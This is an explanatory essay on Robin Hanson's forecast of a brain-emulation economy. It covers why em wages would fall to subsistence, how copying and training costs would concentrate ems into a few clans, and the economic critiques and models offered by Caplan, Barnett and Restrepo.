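# Copy clans in Robin Hanson's emulation economy: would a few copied minds come to dominate?

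## What an em is, and what Hanson's scenario assumes

An em, short for brain emulation, is software that reproduces the workings of a particular person's brain closely enough to think and act as that person would. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has been forecasting since the 1990s what an economy would look like once such software is cheap. He expects ems to take nearly all the jobs and to multiply until their pay barely covers the cost of running them. He also expects most of them to be copies of a very small number of people.

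Suppose a company scans a contract lawyer's brain and runs the result on a computer, creating an em that drafts contracts as well as she did. The em agrees to be copied as long as each copy can expect to earn enough to find life worth living. The copies need no schooling, so they start work at once, and they keep multiplying until the fee for drafting a contract falls to the lowest the em will accept. A year later, there are more contract lawyers than before, most of them are copies of her, and many of the previous lawyers have lost their jobs.

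Hanson (1994) set out this case in *If Uploads Come First*, without the one-year date and using "upload" where he now writes "em". His example, contract law, suits the argument because the work needs no body and a large group of identical lawyers could build a reputation more easily than the same number of strangers. He allowed that janitors would hold out longer, and that a family of copies might do badly in trades that prize creativity. It is much harder to say whether copies would also take over the rest of the economy, and whether the lawyer's copies would end up rich or powerful as well as numerous.

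### How a brain becomes a program

In *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Horgan asked Hanson how engineers could emulate brains that scientists cannot explain. Hanson replied that they need to know only how each type of brain cell processes signals, not why the whole brain works. They would also need a scan of a person's brain with enough spatial and chemical detail to show which cells are where and how they connect, and a computer cheap enough to run all the cell models together. Once connected to eyes, ears, hands and a mouth, the emulation should respond as the person would have. Hanson compares this with porting old software. A programmer can write an emulator that makes a new machine behave like an old one, and the old machine's programs will then run on it even if nobody has read their code.

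In 1994 Hanson argued that a workable model of the brain's parts should be possible because physics and biochemistry are finite and local, and because a brain keeps working through small disturbances. A good enough description of each small unit (a synapse, a cell, a cluster of cells) should therefore add up to the right behaviour overall. He expected some early attempts to come close but go mad because the model got a detail wrong, such as the hormonal control of emotion.

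How much of the brain's detail an emulation must copy is still an open question. The podcast host Jim Rutt told Hanson that emulation becomes far harder if the chemical marks on each neuron's genes matter, or the internal state of each synapse. Hanson answered that signal-processing systems tend to keep the parts that carry the signal separate from everything else, as insulation does for a wire, so an emulation should be able to leave out much of the cell. Rutt objected that evolution doesn't work like an engineer and tangles things together. Both points are reasonable, and general principles won't settle how much weight each deserves.

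The computer scientist Lance Fortnow, reviewing Hanson's book on the blog Computational Complexity, thought we were more likely to get machines that do many human tasks without being conscious. That hardly matters for the labour market, since a program that behaved just like the lawyer would take her clients whether or not it felt anything. He also raised the possibility that consciousness depends on quantum entanglement, which would matter more. If it did, nobody could copy an em without destroying the original, so there would be no crowd of identical lawyers. Hanson had already considered a related idea, the physicist Roger Penrose's suggestion that quantum gravity plays a part in the brain, and thought it extremely unlikely.

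### Copies, clans and spurs

The human whose brain is scanned is called the original. Hanson told Fitch in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future* that the first scans will probably destroy the brain. The em starts with the original's character and memories up to the scan, then changes as it has experiences the original never had. Hanson expects the first companies to look for people in occupations with many customers, such as software engineering and law. Chief executives would be a poor choice because nobody needs many of them.

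To copy an em, a computer reads its complete state and writes that state into blank hardware while the first em keeps running. The two minds are identical at that moment, but they begin to diverge as they have different experiences. Either can be copied again, so after a while some copies are nearly identical and others have long separate histories. A clan is all the ems descended by copying from the same original. Its members need not cooperate or even like each other.

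Scott Alexander's *Book Review* on Slate Star Codex gives an example in which Google has a thousand openings for programmers and fills them all with copies of one very smart and very hard-working person.

Many copies would not last long. A spur is a copy made for a short task and then ended or retired. In *The Age of Em* (Hanson 2016), spurs do most of the work. A typical spur might split off at the start of the working day and be gone by the end of it, and many spur tasks take about an hour of the spur's own time. Hanson estimates that using spurs cuts costs by a factor of two or three, but the clan loses whatever the spur would have learned from the job. He thinks ems would come to see a spur's end as something they had chosen not to remember, rather than as a death. Fortnow doubted that ems with human feelings would want such short lives. Hanson replied in the comments that he was relying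 less on rationality than on culture, which can lead people to accept what their society needs from them.

Spurs complicate comparisons of clan size. A clan that makes many hour-long workers could create more ems than any other clan while having only a modest share of the hardware or wages. Hanson uses both "most ems" and "most wages", which are different measures.

### Speed and scale

A brain does many things in parallel, and a parallel program runs faster on more processors, so an em's owner can speed it up by paying for more hardware. Hanson estimates that cost rises in proportion to speed from about a millionth of human speed to about a million times it. He calls an em that runs a thousand times faster than a human a kilo-em, and takes that as the typical speed. Two kilo-ems can meet comfortably in virtual reality only if they are within about 15 kilometres of each other, because a signal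 takes about a tenth of a millisecond to make the 30-kilometre round trip, and a kilo-em experiences that as a tenth of a second. Most ems therefore crowd into a few dense cities.

Hanson expects the em economy to double about once a month, where ours takes around 15 years. He bases this partly on how long today's factories take to produce their own mass in machines, which would limit growth once factories could make workers as fast as they make anything else. He also draws on the historical record, in which farming brought much faster growth than foraging, and industry much faster growth than farming. He guesses from the same record that the era would last a year or two before something else replaced it. At one doubling a month, output would grow about 4,000-fold in one year and nearly 17-million-fold in two.

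Three past eras are weak evidence for a trend, so the exact figure deserves little weight. The argument about wages requires only that the number of ems can grow faster than the wealth available to support them.

None of this would feel fast to a kilo-em, who lives through a thousand years for every calendar year. She would experience about 83 years between doublings of the economy, so growth would seem slower to her than ours does to us. Hanson told Rutt that this is also roughly how long an em can work before her mind becomes too fragile to compete with younger ones, so a kilo-em can finish a career before the economy changes very much. A slower em's job would change during her career. An era of two calendar years would amount to about two thousand years of history at the typical em's speed, which is a long time for some clans to grow and others to disappear.

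### Five assumptions

The scenario depends on the following:

1. Engineers can emulate brains before anyone understands them. The porting argument is meant to establish this. It also makes ems thoroughly human workers, with the ambitions, moods and quarrels of the people they came from.
2. Engineers can tweak an em but cannot redesign it. Hanson told Fitch that you can turn an em on or off, copy it, erase it, or run it fast or slow, and that there isn't much else you can do. His book allows for about a thousand useful tweaks, all of limited effect. The assumption matters a great deal for clans. If engineers could rebuild a mediocre mind into an excellent one, or merge the best parts of several people, it would hardly matter whose brain they had started with.
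3. Hardware is cheap. An em has to cost less than a human worker in almost every job, and the age of em begins only when computers have reached that price.
4. Markets are competitive and lightly regulated. Employers can hire any em on offer, and nobody stops a willing em from making copies or an investor from paying for them. Hanson admits that this is a simplification, of the kind theorists make when they look for their keys under the lamppost. For the same reason he describes the new economy once it has settled down, and mostly leaves aside the upheaval on the way there.
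5. Other AI is still less than halfway to human level when ems arrive, so that there is plenty of work for them. Hanson had asked AI researchers how far their own subfields had come in 20 years. The median answer was 5 to 10 percent of the way to human ability, which at a steady pace means two to four centuries for the whole distance, an estimate that AI progress has since left looking far too slow.

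### A forecast and its history

Hanson published the 1994 essay in the magazine *Extropy*, after nine years in AI research. It already contains most of the later argument but puts more stress on evolution. He wrote that cheap copying could once again make Darwinian selection of human values a powerful force in history. *The Age of Em* came out in June 2016 and describes the same world in great detail, covering topics from cooling pipes to swearing. A revised paperback followed in June 2018 with 18 percent more text. Hanson's *Age of Em Paperback* lists the new sections, including one on slavery and one on "foom", the idea that a single AI might suddenly race ahead of everything else. Hanson (2026) was still presenting the scenario in *The Age of EM*.

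He offers the scenario as a forecast, not a recommendation. "I'm not advocating for this world," he told Klein (2016), in *Q&A With Robin Hanson*. In a passage in the Future of Life Institute's *Robin Hanson on The Age of Em* (2016), he calls such a forecast a "no-action baseline", meaning that we first work out what happens if nobody intervenes and then ask what to change. In the paperback's preface, Hanson explains that he avoids saying whether he loves or hates the em world because critics could then accuse him of bending the analysis to suit. His forecasts and recommendations are not entirely separate. In 1994 he argued against delaying the technology, and in the book he favours speeding up research on cell models and finds that the em world does rather well by utilitarian standards. But one can reject those views and still think he is right about wages or clans.

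Hanson's confidence in his scenario has changed. Fitch notes that the book put the odds of a completely accurate forecast at less than one in a thousand. Slate Star Codex quotes the hardback on the looser test of whether the forecast is a useful guide to the future, giving odds of at least 30 percent if the key assumptions hold and at least 10 percent overall. The paperback's preface gives at least 5 percent overall. In *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, Hanson later went up to 80 percent, arguing that no single team is likely to invent general AI in one stroke and that the scenario applies if ems win only some share of the world's work, perhaps a tenth of world income.

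### Four claims

The forecast about copied minds contains four separate claims:

1. Wages fall, until an em earns little more than the cost of the hardware, energy and other services that keep it running.
2. A few originals supply most of the ems, about a thousand people or fewer.
3. Selection favours certain minds and values, above all those of capable people who will accept copying and low pay.
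4. Those minds also come to hold the wealth and power.

These claims are separate, though Hanson's example of the contract lawyer makes each seem to follow from the last. Most people earned near-subsistence wages before the industrial era, and those workers were all different, so low wages don't require a workforce of copies. A few originals could also fill most jobs simply because somebody scanned them first, in which case the winning values would owe a good deal to luck.

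The step to wealth and power is the least secure. The lawyer's copies may do nearly all the legal work while much of what they earn goes to whoever lent the money for their hardware. In 1994, Hanson expected selection to favour lineages that earn the highest long-term return on their investments, and he expected lineages too reluctant to copy themselves to end up with a shrinking share of total wealth. But he also thought that wealth per copy might well fall in the most copied families, and that people who declined to be copied much could leave descendants who were rich but marginal.

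## Why wages would fall to the cost of running an em

Hanson's argument about wages starts with whether the contract lawyer would agree to be copied. He supposes that she doesn't care either way whether there are more people like her, and that someone else offers to pay for the copy. She would keep her job, her spouse and her paintings, and the copy would have to start over without them. He thinks she might well agree if the copy's wages, plus interest on any money it starts with, would cover the least she could live on and still find life worth living.

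Now suppose nobody offers to pay for a copy's hardware. If contract lawyers earn well above her minimum, the copy can borrow the money, repay the loan out of its fees and still be glad to exist. Hanson adds that the loan might work more like a joint investment, with the lender sharing the risk. In reality the lawyer probably does have feelings about copies, since she may like the company and dislike the competition. Those feelings change the lowest wage at which she would agree to be copied, but there is still such a wage, and she will go on making copies as long as they can expect to earn more than that.

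Each new copy of an em pushes the fee for her work down, and copying stops when the fee reaches the lowest she will accept. If another capable em will accept less, copies of that em push the fee down further. Hanson measures these minimums per piece of work, so an em who drafts contracts twice as fast can accept the same fee and earn twice as much an hour.

Suppose companies have scanned a thousand equally good lawyers. All but two insist on at least $50 an hour, and those two will work for $3. In an ordinary labour market, the two would fill two jobs and barely affect anyone else's wage. But ems can be copied, so those two can fill every vacancy that pays more than $3, and the wage falls towards $3 for everyone. So Hanson can concede that perhaps most ems would refuse to be copied on such terms. He needs only "a few" who accept, which a footnote defines as enough that they can't conspire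 to keep their wages high.

The same reasoning applies to trades no em has learned. If the wage in a trade exceeds an em's minimum by more than the cost of learning the work, and somebody will lend the money, making copies and training them is profitable. Hanson expects this to take longer, because people learn most jobs by working alongside others who already do them.

A large em population can arise without anybody wanting one, because each copy only has to pay off for whoever financed it. Bill Woolsey, commenting on Econlib (2016), asked why anybody would want so many ems. In the classic account of overpopulation, numbers grow because people want sex and children, and he could see no equivalent for software. Woolsey had also asked what all these ems would produce. In the comments on an earlier Econlib post, Hanson told him that a subsistence economy mostly produces what its members need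 to subsist, which for ems means computers, energy, cooling, structures and communication.

### What the wage has to cover

Hanson gave a formula for the final wage in io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*. For each type of job, the wage must fall to the sum of three things:

- the cost of renting and running the hardware for one em;
- the cost of training an em for the job, divided by the number of trained copies;
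- whatever extra payoff it takes to get two productive ems to compete for the job.

Suppose hardware, energy and cooling cost $2 for each hour of work, and it costs $5 million to find and train a first-rate contract lawyer who can then work for 100,000 hours. If she is never copied, her training adds $50 to the cost of each hour. With ten copies it adds $5, and with a thousand it adds 5 cents. The hourly cost therefore falls very close to $2 in a trade with many customers, but stays high in one that needs only a handful of workers.

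The third item is needed because the only em in a trade could limit her copies and charge what she liked. A second capable em who is willing to compete takes that power away. The extra payoff is close to nothing if plenty of ems can do the job and would enjoy it, but it could be large if hardly any can do it or nearly all hate it.

When the second and third items are small, wages fall close to the em subsistence wage, the pay that just covers an em's running costs. In the summary of his book, Hanson estimates that almost all wages will be within roughly a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities once 1,000 people have been scanned and engineers have found 1,000 useful tweaks. With a running cost of $2, that allows wages of up to about $8. Most of the extra pay that clever or healthy people now earn would disappear, since the most skilled em is as easy to copy as any other.

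A factor of four allows for very different lives. A reviewer of Hanson's book, writing on the blog Bayesian Investor, wanted to know whether typical pay would be 50 percent or 1 percent above subsistence. An unsigned commenter, replying under the review as if they were Hanson, guessed 10 percent and said that it would vary between individuals.

### More pay in total, less for each worker

The change in total pay depends on how many more workers employers hire as labour gets cheaper. Economists measure this by the elasticity of demand for labour, which is the percentage rise in jobs when the wage falls by 1 percent. If the elasticity is constant, a wage that falls to a fiftieth of its old level multiplies the number of jobs by 50 raised to the power of the elasticity. The table shows the effects of a wage falling from 100 to 2.

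| Elasticity | Jobs multiply by | Total pay multiplies by | Doublings of the workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 | 0.14 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 50 | 1 | 5.6 |
| 1.5 | 354 | 7 | 8.5 |
| 2.5 | 17,700 | 354 | 14.1 |

At an elasticity of 1, there are fifty times as many workers and total pay is unchanged. At 1.5, total pay rises about sevenfold, but it is split among 354 times as many workers, so each still gets 2. Total wages can therefore be far higher than today while each worker earns a fiftieth as much.

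Contract law may belong in the top row, because people want only so many contracts at any price. The economy as a whole has more ways to use cheap workers. Hanson expected firms to replace equipment with labour as wages fell, so that a low-paid em would work with fewer computers and other aids than a well-paid human does. In the summary of Hanson's book, wages also take a rising share of world income, which in an economy of fixed size would require an elasticity above 1.

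### Two centuries of rising pay

Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that wages fall to near subsistence when population can grow faster than output, and economists call such an economy Malthusian. Since then, population and wages have both risen enormously. Bryan Caplan, an economist and one of Hanson's sharpest critics, wrote on Econlib that Malthus's model had been a colossal failure for biological humans for centuries, but he thought it would prove accurate once we could copy minds like software.

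Malthus overestimated how fast people would multiply. Bostrom (2004) points out in *The Future of Human Evolution* that average income rises whenever output grows faster than population, as it has for a long time. A couple can have at most about one child a year, the child takes some fifteen years to reach sexual maturity, and most couples in rich countries want far fewer children than they could support. A copy of an em is an adult from the start. Bostrom thinks a population of uploads could double in days or less, which no economy could match.

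Even the most fertile human groups have grown only about as fast as the modern economy. In a footnote to his 1994 essay, Hanson mentions the Hutterites, a religious group in the United States who averaged nine children per family for a century. If all nine grew up and had families as large, each generation would be four and a half times the size of the last. With thirty-year generations, the group would double about every 14 years, while the world economy doubles about every 15. If everyone had had families that large, two centuries of economic growth would have raised wages very little.

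In his Singularity Summit talk *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, Hanson (2012) made the same point in terms of factories. We can already make machines very quickly, but we can't make workers quickly, and giving one worker 1,000 machines is not much better than giving her 500. Once factories can also make substitutes for workers, he expects wages to fall very fast unless somebody intervenes drastically worldwide.

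### Would machine labour really be cheap?

Matthew Barnett, then at the research organisation Epoch AI, made a similar argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means technology that can replace human workers in every task, including physical ones. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, starts from a standard equation for a country's output:

Y = A × L^a × K^b

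Here L is the amount of labour, K is the amount of capital such as factories and roads, A is the level of technology, and a and b are fractions. In a competitive market the wage equals what one more worker adds to output, which is a × A × L^(a−1) × K^b. Because a is less than 1, adding workers lowers the wage, while more capital or better technology raises it. If a is 0.6, for example, multiplying the number of workers by 100 with the same capital and technology would cut the wage by about 84 percent. The elasticity is then 2.5, so cutting the wage to a fiftieth would take the 17,700-fold increase in workers in the last row of the table.

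However, capital would grow too. Barnett describes a well-known thought experiment in which someone duplicates the whole Earth, with all its workers, tools and land. Each Earth produces what the first one did, and nobody's wage changes. For wages to fall, some other input has to grow more slowly than the number of workers. In the short run, Barnett thinks it could be ordinary capital, since the world's computing power doubles every few years, while doubling the American railway network would be a huge job. In the long run it would be land and energy, which investment can't create. Better technology can make up for the shortage, perhaps for a long time, but not forever. Productivity growth of just 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per unit of input by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

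Barnett guesses there is a 1 in 3 chance that human wages will fall below human subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. He accepts the common reply that people will always have a comparative advantage in something, meaning a task at which they are least outclassed. But he says this guarantees only that humans and machines gain from trading with each other, not that the human's share will buy enough food.

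How soon land would matter depends heavily on its share of output. Suppose the exponents are 0.6 for labour, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land. If labour and capital both grow a hundredfold on the same land, wages drop by only about 37 percent. For wages to fall to a fiftieth of their old level, both would have to grow by a factor of about 10^17. A shortage of land is therefore a good reason to expect low wages eventually, but not within Hanson's year or two.

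Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, is more optimistic about human pay. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which computers can do any work if they have enough processing power, and the supply of that power grows without limit. A worker is then worth the computing power she saves, so her wage can't exceed the cost of the computing that would replace her. Restrepo still finds that human wages end up higher on average than before AGI. His model has no fixed supply of land to limit output, and computing power stays valuable because it has so many other uses.

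Restrepo and Hanson agree more than they seem to, because the rent on a computer rises with what ems can earn, as investors compete for machines to run them on. Even a highly paid em therefore lives at subsistence, since it pays nearly all of its wage to the owner of its hardware. A human doing the same job for the same wage needs no processor, so she may live well. Whether she can live on an em's wage depends on how cheap hardware has become compared with food, and Hanson assumes that it has become very cheap.

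Restrepo and Hanson also define labour income differently, so their forecasts for its share of total income only look contradictory. Restrepo counts only human pay and expects the share to fall to zero. Hanson counts what ems earn, even if it is all spent on hardware, and expects the share to grow.

Machines have helped to raise wages for most of the industrial era, but ems would lower them because they could also do the work that other machines leave to people. A power loom replaced weavers but still needed somebody to run it, and an em could do that job too. In Hanson's growth model in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, computers at first do only the few jobs that suit them best, and human wages rise as computers improve. Later they can do most jobs, and wages start to fall along with the price of computers.

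Lower wages would not necessarily make humans worse off. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect wages to collapse, possibly below subsistence, while most people become much better off on other income such as investment returns.

### How fast could the ems arrive?

Caplan's strongest objection is to the speed of growth. On Econlib, he called monthly doubling of the world economy Hanson's "single craziest claim". The book's evidence includes a 3D printer that can print about half of its own parts in about three days. If the other half took as long to make, the printer could reproduce itself in a week, and if that half took ten times longer, it would need five weeks. Caplan answered that the real world has hundreds of bottlenecks. He argued that zoning rules alone could stop such growth, and that natural resources and good locations would run short. Any crucial task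 that ems did badly would also have to wait for humans. He said he would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's growth rate.

Hanson replied, in an exchange that Caplan posted on Econlib, that people could have said the same before farming or industry. Obstacles delayed both until people overcame them. Hanson added that the first city or nation to clear such obstacles might dominate the world, which gives them a strong incentive to try. Caplan thought this missed the difficulty of growing so fast, because an economy that doubles every month runs into new bottlenecks at an accelerating rate. Even if ems arrived, he put the chance of monthly doubling at one in a million, which he considered a generous estimate.

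Caplan is right that the evidence for monthly doubling is thin. A printer that makes half of its own parts is far from a chip factory that makes another chip factory. Odds of one in a million are also hard to defend, because growth has sped up enormously before. But wages could fall even if doubling took much longer than a month. In the table, the workforce has to double eight and a half times at an elasticity of 1.5, which takes less than nine months at one doubling a month. If the number of ems doubled every two years, which is closer to the pace at which computing power has grown, it would take 17 years, or 28 years at an elasticity of 2.5.

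Those times start from the day when there are as many ems as there were human workers, and reaching that number could take even longer. Restrepo cites estimates that the world's computers can perform about 10^21 operations a second and that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18. If so, all the computers on Earth could run somewhere between 1,000 and 100,000 brains at human speed, and a detailed emulation might need much more computing power than the brain itself. Hanson avoids this problem by starting his era only when hardware is cheap, so his forecast for wages is much firmer than any date for it.

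Wages also depend on what is in short supply. If planners refuse permission for data centres, ems stay scarce and well paid. But if there are plenty of data centres and too little land, ore or laboratory space, each em has less to work with and wages fall sooner. Some of the obstacles on Caplan's list would therefore both slow the economy and make its workers poorer.

### Ems who hold out for more

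The wage argument also assumes that enough ems are willing to copy themselves to fill new jobs, and that ems have not organized to avoid competing with each other. The book states both assumptions in a passage Caplan quotes on Econlib.

Workers can hold wages up without a union. In *Social Norms as a Determinant of Aggregate Labor Supply*, Breza, Kaur and Krishnaswamy (2019) ran an experiment with employers in 183 local labour markets in rural India, where many people were out of work. Only 1.8 percent of agricultural workers would accept a job below the going wage when other workers could see their choice, compared with 26 percent when they could not. So social pressure can keep many poor people from undercutting each other, at least while they can see one another's choices.

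Ems might watch each other even more closely than villagers do, but a single defector would threaten them much more. An em who breaks ranks needs only a lender and some hardware to make enough copies of itself to take every job, whereas a villager can take just one. Copies of one person might find it easier to stick together, but that helps them only if no other capable em will do the work for less.

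If a group of ems did manage to control a whole trade, their most profitable wage would follow the standard formula for a monopolist's price, cost × elasticity ÷ (elasticity − 1). With a running cost of 2 and an elasticity of 1.5, they would charge 6, which is three times the competitive wage but still only 6 percent of what human lawyers used to earn. There would be 68 times as many jobs as at the start, instead of 354 times as many. Collusion would raise wages more in trades where the elasticity is 1 or less, because the group would always gain by raising its price until it became worth hiring a human or training a rival em.

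Ems could also refuse to create copies who would be poor. Hanson agreed that few of the people who would make productive uploads today would work for subsistence pay, and that if people's values stayed the same, this would keep wages from falling to subsistence. But he expected copying to change which values were common. Until then, the outcome depends on how rare willing people are. If 1 percent of capable people would accept a very low wage and companies scanned 1,000 at random, they would almost certainly find at least two. If only one in a thousand would accept, the chance of finding at least two is about 26 percent. Companies would look for willing people instead of choosing at random, so their chances would be better than these figures.

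Such people may not be very rare. One participant in *Superintelligence 18*, an online discussion of a book by Bostrom, suggested looking for egoists who don't identify with their copies and so don't much care what happens to them. Being poor might also be less unpleasant for an em than for a human. According to the summary of Hanson's book, a low-paid em need not suffer hunger, pain, sickness or grime.

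Caplan doubted that the em's opinion would matter much. In a July 2016 post on Econlib, he argued that humans would control ems from the start, breed them for docility as farmers breed animals, and threaten them with horrible pain if they underperformed. Hanson had told io9 that slavery brings little profit when wages are near subsistence, because keeping a slave costs almost as much as hiring a free worker. That would weaken the motive for owning ems once wages had fallen, but not in the early years, when a copy might earn 100 and cost 2 to run, and an owner who ignored its refusal could keep the other 98.

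## Why most ems would be copies of a few people

Ten billion ems on subsistence pay could be copies of ten billion different people, or of a handful. Hanson has always expected something closer to a handful, though his figures vary widely. In 1994, he thought that billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads might fill almost all the niches in the labour market. Slides for one of his later talks put most ems in fewer than about 300 clans. In *The Future of Inequality*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, most ems come from a few hundred well-known clans, and probably no clan has more than a third of the total. In the *Introduction* to *The Age of Em*, most ems descend from the thousand people best suited to em jobs. In his chapter summaries, the 1,000 most productive clans earn most wages.

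Other accounts are less precise than the book. *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Reason's review of the book, describes an em world that starts from only a few hundred uploaded brains, or perhaps a thousand, each with billions or even trillions of copies. In the book, the thousand are the winners from a larger group, and rarer clans also exist, though members of the common clans discriminate against them. Writers who refer to "a few thousand" originals overstate Hanson's figure.

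Hanson's figures also mix shares of ems with shares of wages, and spurs can make the two very different. But even his highest figure, a thousand people out of ten billion, is only one in ten million.

### One worker for every vacancy

The best contract lawyer can take only so many clients, so nearly all clients have to hire someone worse. Once she is software that can be copied, every client can hire her, and a lawyer who is only slightly worse may get no work.

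The economist Sherwin Rosen described a milder version of this, the superstar effect, which appears when one person's work can reach a large market. Epoch AI's *Economics of Superstar AI Researchers* gives the example of the sprinter Usain Bolt, whom potentially billions of people watched win the 100 metres. Pay varies far more among actors and musicians than among plumbers, nurses and truck drivers, who serve one client at a time. Copying would let a plumber serve as large a market as a musician, but each copy would earn little more than its running costs, so success would mostly mean a bigger clan.

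Copying also removes a protection that ordinary workers have today. A lawyer may hire a typist who types more slowly than she does, because her own hours are scarce and better spent on law. An em lawyer who is also the fastest typist can make a copy of herself to do the typing. Since a brilliant em costs no more to run than a mediocre one, the mediocre em needs to be better than the brilliant one at some job, not just less bad at typing than at law.

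Training favours large clans even more, because a clan pays for it once however many copies it makes. In 1994 Hanson compared this with software, which is expensive to write and almost free to copy. The lawyer in the earlier example costs $2 an hour to run and $5 million to find and train. An established clan has already spent the $5 million, so in a price war it can cut its price to $2 an hour. A newcomer who is 3 percent more productive can charge $2.06 an hour and still match the clan's price for the same amount of work. That leaves her 6 cents an hour above her running cost, or $6,000 over a career of 100,000 hours, so she needs work for about 830 copies to earn back her $5 million.

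A newcomer can easily do that in a trade that employs a million ems, and she replaces the established clan. In a trade that employs 500, she can't, so the lawyer who trained first keeps the work even though someone better exists. Being early should therefore count for more in small trades than in big ones, where talent should decide who gets the work.

Hanson wrote in 1994 that the earliest uploads would have a strong advantage if scanning cost far more than copying, or if hardware were so cheap that even the first uploads ran very fast. At a thousand times human speed, a head start of two weeks gives an em 38 more years of experience than her rival. She would also have a track record. Hanson suggested in a footnote that many of the first uploads might be cryonics patients, people frozen after death in the hope of revival, if it was easier to get legal permission to dissect their brains.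 These patients are unlikely to include the best lawyer or programmer in the world, so if they kept their lead, it would be mostly because they were scanned first.

Their lead might not last, though. A kilo-em's career lasts only about five weeks, after which her extra experience is a handicap. Hanson also expects the first scans to be of people at the peak of their careers, and later scans to be of young people who are better at learning. The young would have a good chance of taking over, at least in large trades.

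The common clans would also have the advantage of being familiar to everyone. Each goes by a single name, such as "John". Foragers dealt mainly with people they had known all their lives, and Hanson thinks ems might return to a similar life by sticking to a few hundred familiar types. An employer who has worked with dozens of Johns knows what the next one will be like, so a stranger with a slightly better test score is a riskier hire. This argument implies a limit on the number of popular clans even where talent is plentiful, because nobody can know thousands of personalities well. It seems to me the weakest reason for concentration, since employers could look up the records of any clan they had never met.

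### How much better is the best?

Hanson calculated the size of the winner's advantage in *Boost For Being Best*, an Overcoming Bias post that he drafted as new text for the paperback. He assumes that ability at some task follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) and that employers can choose from 10 billion people. On average, the best of them will be about 6.4 standard deviations above the mean. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, a guide to such calculations, gives 6.45. Hanson opens the post by saying that one person in ten billion is six or more standard deviations above the mean. The correct figure is about one in a billion, but the error doesn't affect the rest of his argument.

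The people at the very top are close together in ability. The best is on average 0.147 standard deviations ahead of the second best, who is 0.075 ahead of the third, who is 0.05 ahead of the fourth. Hanson converts ability into output with a log-normal distribution, in which each standard deviation multiplies productivity by the same factor, which his results imply is about 1.26. The best person is then four to five times as productive as the median person (1.26 to the power of 6.4), but only a little over 3 percent more productive than the second best (1.26 to the power of 0.147).

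The best clan can keep only that 3 percent, because employers will switch if it charges more than 3 percent above the runner-up's lowest price. Hanson assumes that ems are most productive working 70 hours a week, or ten hours a day, so 3 percent is worth about 20 minutes of extra leisure a day. Ems would also get the roughly six minutes of breaks per hour that they need to do their best work.

He thinks 20 minutes is too low. Ems have to be the right age, which shrinks the pool of candidates and slightly widens the gaps at the top. Clans may also differ in wealth. Over the previous 11 years, each of the five richest people on Earth had been about 10 percent richer than the next, and a similar gap in income would pay for an hour of leisure a day. The two best clans might also agree on wages and compete only with the third, which could let them take 30 and 10 extra minutes instead of 20 and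 none. Hanson's final estimate is two to six minutes of leisure per hour of work.

His remaining reason is that most human traits have thicker tails than the normal distribution, so extreme cases are more common. This could matter much more than the other reasons. If productivity followed a power law in which doubling the standard left an eighth as many people who could meet it, the best person would have an even chance of being at least 26 percent more productive than the runner-up, however many candidates there were. A clan with that lead would be very hard to displace and could live quite well.

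A commenter on Overcoming Bias objected that the gap between the best and the median grows with the difficulty of the job, and becomes infinite once half of all people can't do it. That is true, but the best person competes for the job with the runner-up, not the median person. If one standard deviation multiplied output by 1.65 instead of 1.26, the best person would be about 25 times as productive as the median but still only 8 percent more productive than the runner-up. Hard jobs help the best clan only if the second-best clan, like the median person, finds them much harder than the best clan does.

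Another reader thought the surplus would vanish because a copy facing deletion would undercut its own clan by a cent. Hanson answered that clans would hold their members to contracts, since a clan that couldn't recover the cost of training and marketing would go bankrupt. Neither reader doubted that the best would get the work. When someone asked why the top clan's leisure mattered, Hanson replied that "almost all ems are the very best at what they do."

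### Why one clan would not do everything

The best lawyer is unlikely to also be the best programmer, even if the two skills are correlated. Suppose the correlation is 0.5, which is fairly high. Someone 6.4 standard deviations above the mean in law will then be, on average, about 3.2 above it in programming. Only about one person in 1,450 is better than that, but in a world of ten billion that is nearly seven million people. With Hanson's factor of 1.26, the best of them is about twice as productive at programming as the lawyer. Even at a correlation of 0.9, around 40 people would typically be better programmers, and the best would be about 16 percent more productive than the lawyer.

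How many clans succeed therefore depends largely on how many kinds of work are really different. One clan may draft both contracts and patents, saving on training, if the two need nearly the same talents. But if selling houses and selling insurance suit different people, there is room for two clans. In *What If Everyone Was A Clone?*, an essay on a similar world, clans sort themselves over many lifetimes into the occupations that suit them, because well-suited clans are much cheaper to recruit and train. More specialization should mean more clans, at least until the specialities become too small to cover the cost of separate training.

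Employers would also have reasons to mix clans within one job. Thinking alike would hurt a family of copies in any work that depends on catching mistakes, as well as in the creative trades where Hanson thought it might do badly. Suppose an em gives the right answer 90 percent of the time. If three copies of her always make the same mistakes, asking all three is no better than asking one. If an employer replaces two of them with ems from different clans who are right only 85 percent of the time but make their mistakes independently, a majority vote is right about 95 percent of the time.

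Real copies would be somewhat less uniform, since they diverge with experience. But Hanson expects work teams to combine different thinking styles and sources of information. He also thinks ems would prefer only one member of each clan in any social setting, because meeting copies of yourself complicates relationships. If teams of ten followed that rule, no clan could fill more than a tenth of the places. Each clan could still have a member in every team, and employers could copy a whole team a million times, so ten clans might be enough to staff a very large industry.

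### Measuring concentration

"A few hundred clans" could mean 300 clans of equal size, or one clan with most of the ems and 299 sharing the rest. The effective number of clans distinguishes these cases. It equals one divided by the sum of the squares of each clan's share of all ems. Ten equal clans have an effective number of 10. If one of the ten has 90 percent of the ems and the others split the rest equally, the effective number is about 1.2.

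Suppose there are exactly 1,000 clans and the size of a clan is proportional to r^(−1/a), where r is its rank and a is the tail power of this power law. At a = 1, known as Zipf's law, the second-largest clan is half the size of the largest, and the third-largest is one third the size. Lower values of a mean more inequality. The last column of the table lists the groups for which Hanson reports roughly that tail power.

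| a | Largest clan's share | Effective number of clans | Clans needed for half of all ems | Hanson's comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6% | 510 | 262 | People sharing a family name |
| 1.4 | 4.5% | 175 | 130 | Individual wealth today |
| 1 | 13% | 34 | 24 | Cities, nations and firms |
| 0.5 | 61% | 2.5 | 1 | Brands within a product category |
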